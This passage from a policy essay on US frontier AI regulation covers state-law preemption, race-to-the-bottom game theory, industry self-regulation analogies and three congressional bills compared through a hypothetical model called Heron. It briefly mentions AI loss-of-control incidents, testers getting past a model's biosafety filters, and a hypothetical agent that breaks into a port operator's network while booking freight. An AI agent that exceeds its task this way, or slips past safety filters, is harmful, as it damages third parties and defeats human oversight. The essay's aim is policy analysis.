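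So far, however, the three state laws mostly agree. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that together they amount to a national standard in practice, an outcome OpenAI has endorsed and calls "reverse federalism". Developers can handle most of the remaining differences by obeying the strictest version. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline. The burden on startups, a common complaint about state AI laws, is also slight here because most of the duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

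The complaint about fifty rulebooks could become more accurate. New York's new office may write rules that California and Illinois don't have. If California ordered shutdowns and set its own safety standards, its requirements would be quite different from Illinois's. If two states required incompatible tests, a developer couldn't satisfy both by following the stricter law.

Opponents of preemption object most to what would replace the state laws. Those laws are the only enforceable rules in the United States written for frontier developers, and the federal replacements have ranged from nothing, in 2025, to promises of something later. Even a federal copy of SB 53 could be a loss if it preempted state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers SB 53 too weak to be the national standard, and quotes Newsom's own verdict that it "does a little, not enough". A preemptive national version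 would cancel the Illinois audits and block further California rules, and only Congress could fix it if it proved inadequate.

The public would lose less from preemption today than that argument implies, because the state laws have done little so far. California hasn't fined anyone under SB 53, and the law's reporting rule didn't cover the biggest incident. Bonta's suit relies on general statutes, which a ban on AI-specific laws probably wouldn't affect. The public would lose more from preemption in 2027, when New York can start writing rules, and more still in 2028, when the first Illinois auditors start work.

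Much of the conflict is over whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling would stop states from requiring more than the federal rule. A floor would set a minimum for every developer that states could add to, so the public would keep any stronger state protections, but companies wouldn't get the single rulebook they want. CSIS describes the states as testing approaches that Congress could later adopt, and notes that only the modest ones, close to what companies already did, have become law. A federal ceiling at that level would require little that the leading developers don't already do.

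## The case for a regulator created by statute

Supporters of a federal regulator want a public body that can judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, which no state official clearly has the authority to do. They make five largely independent arguments, so someone who rejects the one about corporate conflicts of interest might still accept the one about competition.

### Harm to outsiders

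A company takes enough care on its own only if it pays for the harm it causes. In a catastrophe involving a frontier model, most victims would be people who never bought the product or agreed to the risk. So developers will take too little care unless someone with authority over them requires more.

Suppose, for illustration, that skipping a month of tests earns a developer an extra $100 million and adds a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that costs other people $50 billion. The average cost to other people is $500 million, five times the developer's gain, but a developer that counts only its own money will still skip the tests.

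The usual reply is that courts can make the company pay. A developer that expected to be liable for the whole $50 billion would run the tests, and no official would need to understand AI. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, examines when this works. Lawsuits work better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and lawsuits also cost less to run because courts act only after someone is hurt. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the damage, or when victims might never bring a successful case.

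Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits. But a developer worth $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so it would value the one-in-100 risk at $50 million and skip the tests anyway. The largest developers are worth much more than that, so the limit matters for them only in a worse disaster. Thomas argues that they will discount such a disaster because they couldn't pay for it, and that a court may be unable to undo the harm. Insurance would cover little of the shortfall. Even in nuclear power, he notes, the whole pool of private insurers offers policies of only $500 million.

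Liability therefore works well for ordinary accidents but poorly for catastrophes. Congress could also combine liability with a regulator, as it does for drugs and aircraft.

### Competition punishes the careful developer

Safety work takes time, and a rival that skips it can win customers and investors in the meantime. Each developer therefore has a reason to cut back on it, even if they would all prefer that everyone kept doing it. Only a rule that binds every developer removes that reason.

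Company leaders describe their position in much the same way. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Thomas says that OpenAI shortened its pre-release safety tests in response to competitive pressure.

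The table shows the problem for two developers, A and B, that each choose between testing a new model for a month and releasing it immediately. The figures are illustrative profits in millions of dollars.

| | B tests | B ships at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 500, B earns 500 | A earns 350, B earns 600 |
| **A ships at once** | A earns 600, B earns 350 | A earns 420, B earns 420 |

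If B tests, A earns $600 million by shipping and $500 million by testing. If B ships, A earns $420 million by shipping and $350 million by testing. A earns more by shipping in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both ship. Each then earns $420 million, because neither gets a lead and both have to repair untested products. Each would have earned $500 million if both had tested.

Now suppose that both companies publicly promise to test. The promises don't change the payoffs. A gains $100 million by breaking its promise if it trusts B, and $70 million if it doesn't. A promise could still work if customers punished a breach severely enough, but they would first have to learn of it.

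If the expected fine for shipping untested is more than $100 million, a developer does better to test, whatever its rival does. If it is between $70 million and $100 million, a developer would test only if it expected its rival to ship untested, so one of them would probably still do so.

The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To make cheating unprofitable, the fine must be more than $200 million if a regulator catches half of all violations, and more than $1 billion if it catches one in ten. The highest fine under the New York and Illinois laws is $3 million, which would reduce the fast developer's profit from $600 million to $597 million even if the state caught every violation. A regulator that could order an untested model off the market wouldn't need such large fines, because the order would take away the lead that made cheating profitable.

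The best objection to this example is that real developers face the same choice again at every release. Suppose each company keeps testing until the other cheats, then ships every later release immediately. A company that cheats would gain $100 million once but lose $80 million on every later release, so a reasonably patient company would keep testing without a regulator.

But each company would have to know whether the other had really tested, and a month of internal testing is hard to see from outside. Restraint also becomes harder to sustain as the number of developers grows. Amodei makes this point in a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), arguing that a single company that abandons restraint can endanger everyone, however careful the others are.

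### Formal models of the race

Economists and AI researchers have developed more general versions of this example. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0, which guarantees disaster if it wins, and 1, which rules disaster out. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

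The model's results depend heavily on enmity, written e. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, while at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins as long as the winner is safe.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the solution for teams that know each other's capabilities. If the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ and the teams' enmity is e, the leader's safety s is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader therefore picks the highest safety at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake, where s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

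With n teams, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity (e) set to 1, the average risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These figures aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a team that takes no safety precautions causes a disaster. The useful result is that more teams and more enmity both increase the risk.

The same formulas show why competitors might welcome a regulator. With two teams and e = 1, each can expect only a sixth of the prize's value, because disaster usually destroys the prize. If a rule forced both to be fully safe, each could expect half.

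Bova and colleagues suggest a private remedy, in which developers pledge part of any enormous future profit to good causes. If both teams pledged half and valued the donations as much as their own profits, the effective enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the risk from 67% to 42%. But every competitor would have to join, and the winner would have to pay even if it were powerful enough to refuse.

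*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) is more favorable to self-policing. It uses a race model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which being safe takes extra resources and slows developers down. In this model, when careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, developers learn to be safe without intervention if carelessness leads to disaster more than 78% of the time. If it leads to disaster less than 33% of the time, they do better as a group by taking the risk. Between those figures, carelessness spreads even though the group would be better off without it.

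Han and colleagues then simulated 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well, and let pairs of them agree to act safely, with a penalty for breaking the agreement. Developers that refused to commit could take risks without punishment, but committed developers didn't act safely when paired with them either. When a developer could slow down a partner that broke the agreement, at little loss to itself, safe behavior prevailed across the dangerous middle range of risk. Where the risk was low, developers stayed free to move fast, whereas punishing all risk-taking would have held back useful innovation.

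Voluntary commitments can therefore be enough, but in this model developers are penalized for breaking them. When punishing a violator harmed the punisher as much as the violator, some developers joined the agreement and then broke it. Punishment by an outside institution worked about as well as punishment by peers. Joining the Accord is also voluntary, but it has no penalty for breaking commitments.

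The model also counts a disaster only as a loss to the careless developer. If it included harm to the public, caution would be worthwhile at risks well below 33%, and fewer races would be better without regulation.

A more recent model gives self-interest a larger role. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximizing companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances steadily. If capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster may end both companies' profits. Both companies race when that danger is low. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety catches up, without government involvement. At levels in between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

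Trust matters a great deal in that middle range. *Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, considers companies that fear their rival will never stop. If that fear is strong enough, both race until disaster. A regulator could help there mainly by giving each company good reason to believe the other will stop.

Other assumptions give bleaker results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the shared catastrophe is, because finishing first is worth so much. Nobody has measured the quantities on which these models differ, such as how much companies fear a disaster, so the models can't show whether restraint would emerge by itself. In all of them, restraint is easier to sustain when cheating is visible and leaves the cheater worse off.

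### Chemicals: promises without penalties

The American chemical industry tested such promises for more than a decade. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a program called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In its early years the program had no outside verification or explicit penalties.

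Andrew King and Michael Lenox evaluated Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They tracked about 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal government, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for plant size and industry. The companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business, and after the program began they improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

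Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data don't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study using data through 2001. They still estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

In another paper the same year, however, they found that the program reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If so, frontier developers will probably keep promises that protect their own business, such as guarding model weights, better than promises that protect strangers.

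The comparison has limits. Chemical companies were subject to federal pollution law throughout, and King and Lenox could use a public record of emissions. No similar record exists for AI risk, so a failure of the same kind would be harder to detect.

### Nuclear power: self-policing beside a regulator

The nuclear industry has the strongest record of self-policing. Reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The public doesn't see the grades, but the operators' chief executives hear them in front of their peers, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

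American nuclear reactors became much safer after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per year of operation in 1980, and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. The industry's self-policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), was not responsible for all of this improvement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, also tightened its rules after the accident. Because every operator joined INPO, there is no comparison group that would show how much difference it made.

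In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees gives INPO much of the credit for improving nuclear safety but argues that its influence depended on the NRC. His main example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO sent the utility a scathing assessment, and the utility's top executives left.

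A defender of self-policing can point out that the NRC was already regulating nuclear plants in 1979 and didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Thomas notes that the industry created INPO after both direct regulation and insurance had failed. The record therefore supports combining an industry body with a regulator more than it supports relying on either one alone.

AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. Most electric utilities of the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could share their safety methods without helping a competitor. They also knew that one more meltdown anywhere might shut down every reactor in the country. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a disaster at one might send its business to the others.

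### Facts that only the company has

Nobody can oversee a model without knowing how the developer trained it, what the tests found and what has gone wrong. The developer holds nearly all of this information and can withhold any of it under a voluntary arrangement, so an overseer needs legal power to demand it.

Recent events support this argument fairly well. California's attorney general seems to have learned through an investigation of many more cases of lost control than OpenAI had published. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations complained to Senate leaders in September that neither lawmakers nor the public has "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do.

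Documents are of little use to an agency that can't interpret them. A company's engineers never write down much of the practical knowledge that matters, and they are expensive to hire. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and eight- or nine-figure offers to top engineers. Federal salaries are far lower. A regulator could have a legal right to information but lose the employees who can interpret it to the companies it regulates.

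Congress can reduce the problem but not solve it. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would let CAISI hire quickly at competitive pay and bring in AI researchers temporarily. Congress could also fund a regulator through compulsory fees on developers, as New York does, and exempt it from the usual pay scales.

Supporters also have to decide who else should see what the regulator learns. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team with a thin lead will cut safety to protect it. Hidden capabilities are the danger in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because they let a company build a lead before its rival can react. The results differ partly because the teams in the older model choose their safety level once, while the companies in the newer one keep watching each other and adjusting. A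 regulator could get around this conflict by collecting the facts in confidence and telling competitors only whether each of them is following the rules.

### A company judging its own release

The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release usually benefit from releasing it. People tend to favor the answer that benefits them, as auditors in Gujarat did when they were paid by the polluting plants they audited. The decision should therefore belong to someone who gains nothing from the release.

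Karpf thinks outside evaluators won't solve this unless the government backs them. Amodei has proposed placing evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, and has compared them to bank supervisors. Karpf answers that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and they fear the fines. Without those pressures, he expects evaluators to work beside engineers who earn several times as much, and eventually to apply for jobs like theirs. He compares this to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its books.

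Government isn't neutral either. It buys AI for the military and wants American developers to stay ahead of China's, so its officials may be eager to approve a model. Companies have reason to be careful, since a disastrous release could ruin them. Anthropic delayed its next training run this autumn without being ordered to.

A statute also doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the regulator hands the decision back to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes as a model, did this with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA has full power to refuse an aircraft, but federal law lets it authorize a manufacturer's employees to check much of the design on its behalf. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. About 45 people in the responsible FAA office oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500.

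The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A House committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the Boeing representatives who answered an internal survey had felt undue pressure in their work for the FAA.

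The MAX is evidence against delegation without enough supervision, but it is also a reason not to expect a regulator to do all the checking itself. The FAA delegates because it could never employ enough engineers to inspect every part, and an AI regulator would be under the same pressure. Supporters can fairly say that the FAA's legal powers still mattered. Other countries' regulators acted first, but the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

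Aviation is also an easier field to regulate. Engineers have spent a century learning why planes crash, and the FAA can ground faulty aircraft. An AI regulator would begin without settled tests, and it couldn't recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Changes of president and of corporate mind

Trump ended Biden's reporting duty by executive order in January 2025, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise about a year later. Neither could have repealed a statute, so anyone who wants a rule to outlast the people now in charge needs to have it written into law.

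Durability is a drawback, however, if the rule is bad. Amodei gives this as his reason for not seeking stricter law earlier. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed legislation might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He preferred laws that required disclosure, so that lawmakers could write better rules once they had evidence.

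Most supporters would deal with this by having Congress set the goals and powers and letting the regulator set the thresholds and tests. But a later administration can then leave a power unused, as happened with the Defense Production Act. Congress can guard against this by writing duties with deadlines, because courts are more willing to order an agency to do what a statute requires than what it merely permits. A law requiring the regulator to test every frontier model within 30 days would be harder to ignore than one that only allowed testing.

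### How the position spread

Sam Altman was the most prominent early supporter. On May 16, 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. In May 2024, they wrote in *The Economist* that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They had an interest in defending their side of the dispute. But OpenAI's nonprofit board had unusually strong formal powers over the company, so its failure to remove Altman is serious evidence against relying on internal controls.

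Altman then moved the other way, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026, lies between his two positions. In it the company accepts that voluntary commitments aren't enough and that elected governments should set the rules. It asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, require yearly outside audits, protect whistleblowers and preserve companies' liability for severe harm. Developers would still make the final decision on every release, and federal law would preempt state laws on the same risks.

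Eight days later, Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for mandatory testing by government or licensed private bodies in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a release, with safeguards against political favoritism. He said Mythos had changed what was possible by proving that the risks were no longer hypothetical.

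In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also asked the US government to develop ways of slowing AI if that became necessary, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). By mid-September, Altman and Amodei both thought development needed to slow down, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Twenty organizations, from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 asking Congress to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. That minimum conflicts with OpenAI's position on preemption.

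In his letter of November 30, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". According to Stanton's summary, Amodei's position had shifted considerably since June, and he now wanted the government to be able to block a frontier model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its public release. Any such decision would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He also asked for a legal limit on how fast AI could be used to improve AI.

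Many people doubt the companies' motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's plan would draw accusations that strict rules were a way to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit his company. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. These suspicions are a good reason not to let the companies draft the law. They don't rebut the arguments about outsiders or competition, which would be just as strong if no company leader had endorsed them.

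Company leaders also agree less than they appear to. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked Congress to require government-backed testing, but OpenAI's blueprint would still let a developer release a model after CAISI had found serious problems with it, while Amodei's plan would let the government block the release.

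## The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed federal regulators for frontier AI since 2023, but Congress has not created one. In early December 2026, three serious bills were before Congress. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary who answers to the president, and let the government block a dangerous model. They differ most over who tests a model and whether its developer needs permission to release it.

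### Earlier proposals

In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a one-page framework for AI legislation. They proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, and a right to sue when AI causes harm.

In the previous U.S. Congress, Senate bill S. 5616 would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own bill in September 2025. It would have set up a testing program in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers would have had to take part before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or pay at least $1 million a day.

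In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes its frontier provisions as making state transparency, auditing and whistleblower rules a national standard. The draft would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and hire outside auditors. It would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for the plans. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, it would also have established CAISI by statute, though CAISI's own standards would have stayed voluntary.

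In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models. The Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption would make the country worse off overall (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

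### The July FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks reworking the frontier part of their draft. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the result as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among five original cosponsors. In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it still had flaws. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July text shows in detail how a federal regulator might work.

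The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports, and license independent verification organizations (IVOs). A developer's duties would depend on its size. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets these tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begun to | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
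| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire an IVO to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

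Most duties in California's law begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, but the FRONTIER Act's spending test would also cover some companies that earn less. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $100 million, for example, would be "large" under the Act. The Under Secretary could raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them, so if better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

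An IVO would have a harder job than a compliance auditor, who checks whether a company followed its own framework. The IVO would have to decide whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits but has a 2% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass if the IVO simply compared the two amounts. Many people would still object to that risk, especially if the benefits went to others.

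An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't make. This gives the IVO a reason to document the problems it finds. But the developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill would rely on conflict-of-interest rules to keep the IVO independent of the industry.

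The power to block a model is narrow. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

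The company would learn the reasons for the order and how to get it lifted. It could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had none of these procedures in June, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to its models. The July bill would also make these emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June letter, since Commerce could have said it was acting on other grounds, such as foreign military intelligence.

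The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that went 100 days without a required audit could owe $100 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. Fines for defying an emergency order would run up to $10 million a day, and willful defiance would be a crime.

The definition of a reportable incident is broader than California's because it includes "loss of control" of a model even if no one is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold, would therefore probably have counted.

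*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, which would have covered the whole industry and which employees couldn't have signed away. An employee could still have reported an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not have stopped the company from firing them for it. The omission looks worse since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

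The regulator also got little attention. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the post of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, although the Under Secretary would have to issue several sets of rules within 180 days. None of the nine sections in the sponsors' summary covers the office's staff or budget. An Under Secretary with few staff to examine IVOs would struggle to notice a bad one, even with the legal power to license them.

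The July bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. States could have kept their general laws, such as those under which California sued OpenAI.

### An autumn without a vote

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked in August for the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing AI models and for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, also a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately. The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached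 the House floor.

Other members had proposed narrower measures or different regulators. In July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well models do AI research by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed having developers report regularly to Homeland Security. She had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state laws, but her plan would override state rules on catastrophic risk, according to her office's summary.

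Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On September 15, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill.

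On September 29, the day Trump and the six companies signed the Accord, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models. The maximum in Trump's June order is 30 days.

### Three bills in December

Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. The same day, Beyer, California Democrat Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of their SAFE AI Act, followed by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

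In the newsletter *Transformer*, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. The table draws on that comparison and marks the details that come from the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
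| Regulator | A new one in the Commerce Department; in July, an Under Secretary | A new one in the Commerce Department | CAISI, in the Commerce Department, with new powers |
| Companies covered | Frontier developers; in July, three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Who sets the standard | No binding federal safety standard; in July, developers wrote frameworks that had to meet minimum requirements | The government decides whether to approve each model | The government |
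| Who tests | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Power to block | Yes; in July, temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risk | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release, and can issue emergency orders to halt a model |
| What a careless developer risks | In July, fines of up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Being refused approval | A blocked release, and liability when its model takes unintended actions against others |
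| Direct limits on automated AI research | No | No | CAISI can impose them |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The last row shows the biggest change since the summer. In June and July, even the sponsors of the leading safety bill treated preemption as part of the deal.

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That is how officials handled GPT-5.6 in the summer, though the June order itself is voluntary. MONITOR would make it illegal for a developer to release a model without approval, which is now only an uncertain expectation.

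The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's idea of placing evaluators with employee-like access inside each company. Under the bill, though, the government would do the testing itself, so a company couldn't get an easier examination by hiring a different evaluator. CAISI would therefore need enough skilled people to work inside every frontier developer at once, and it already has trouble competing for them.

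### One model under three laws

The bills would lead to quite different results for the same model. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue and $40 billion in AI spending over the past three years trains a model called Heron, using well over 10^26 operations. Assume each bill is fully in effect as law, and the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July version's procedures for testing and emergency orders.

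#### Training

The company wants thousands of copies of an older model to design Heron's training and write its code, with almost no human review. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't forbid this. The company would have to follow its own framework, and its IVO could ask for records at any time, but the Commerce Secretary could step in only against an imminent catastrophe. MONITOR requires approval to release a model, so training could presumably go ahead under that bill too.

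Under SAFE, CAISI could already have required a certain level of human oversight, such as having a person approve every significant change to the training code. It could also have capped the computing power the company used for the run. Heron might then take months longer to train, or turn out less capable.

#### Use inside the company

Heron finishes training, and the company wants its engineers to use it for two months before customers get it. Many of the 2026 incidents happened at this stage or earlier.

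Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would follow its own framework to decide whether internal use was safe, and would report any catastrophic risk to the Under Secretary. MONITOR would require approval only when the company wanted to release Heron. Under SAFE, government evaluators would have to test Heron before the engineers could start using it.

#### A worrying test result

Testers find that Heron could substantially help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus. The company has added filters, but a persistent tester gets past them in one attempt out of 50, a rate the company considers good enough.

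Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would weigh this danger against Heron's benefits. If it found the filters inadequate and recommended better ones, the company could still release Heron with that criticism on record, unless the danger was serious and immediate enough for an emergency order. The possibility that an unspecified attacker might use the model next year would be a weak basis for calling a catastrophe "impending".

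Under MONITOR, the company couldn't release Heron until the government approved it. The IVO might reach the same conclusion, but the company would now have to improve the filters or persuade officials that they were good enough. Officials could also hold Heron back by not deciding, unless the law gave them a deadline.

SAFE would let the government set the passing score. If the standard allowed one successful attempt in 1,000, Heron would fail, and the company would know how much it had to improve its filters. If the standard allowed one in 20, Heron would pass, although the Commerce Secretary could still block its release after finding it unacceptably dangerous.

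#### After release

The company improves the filters and releases Heron. Three weeks later, a customer's Heron agent, asked to book freight, breaks into a port operator's network, stopping work for a day and causing $30 million in losses.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report a loss of control. The damage is far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic, so the Secretary could not suspend Heron for this incident alone. He would need evidence that something much worse was about to happen.

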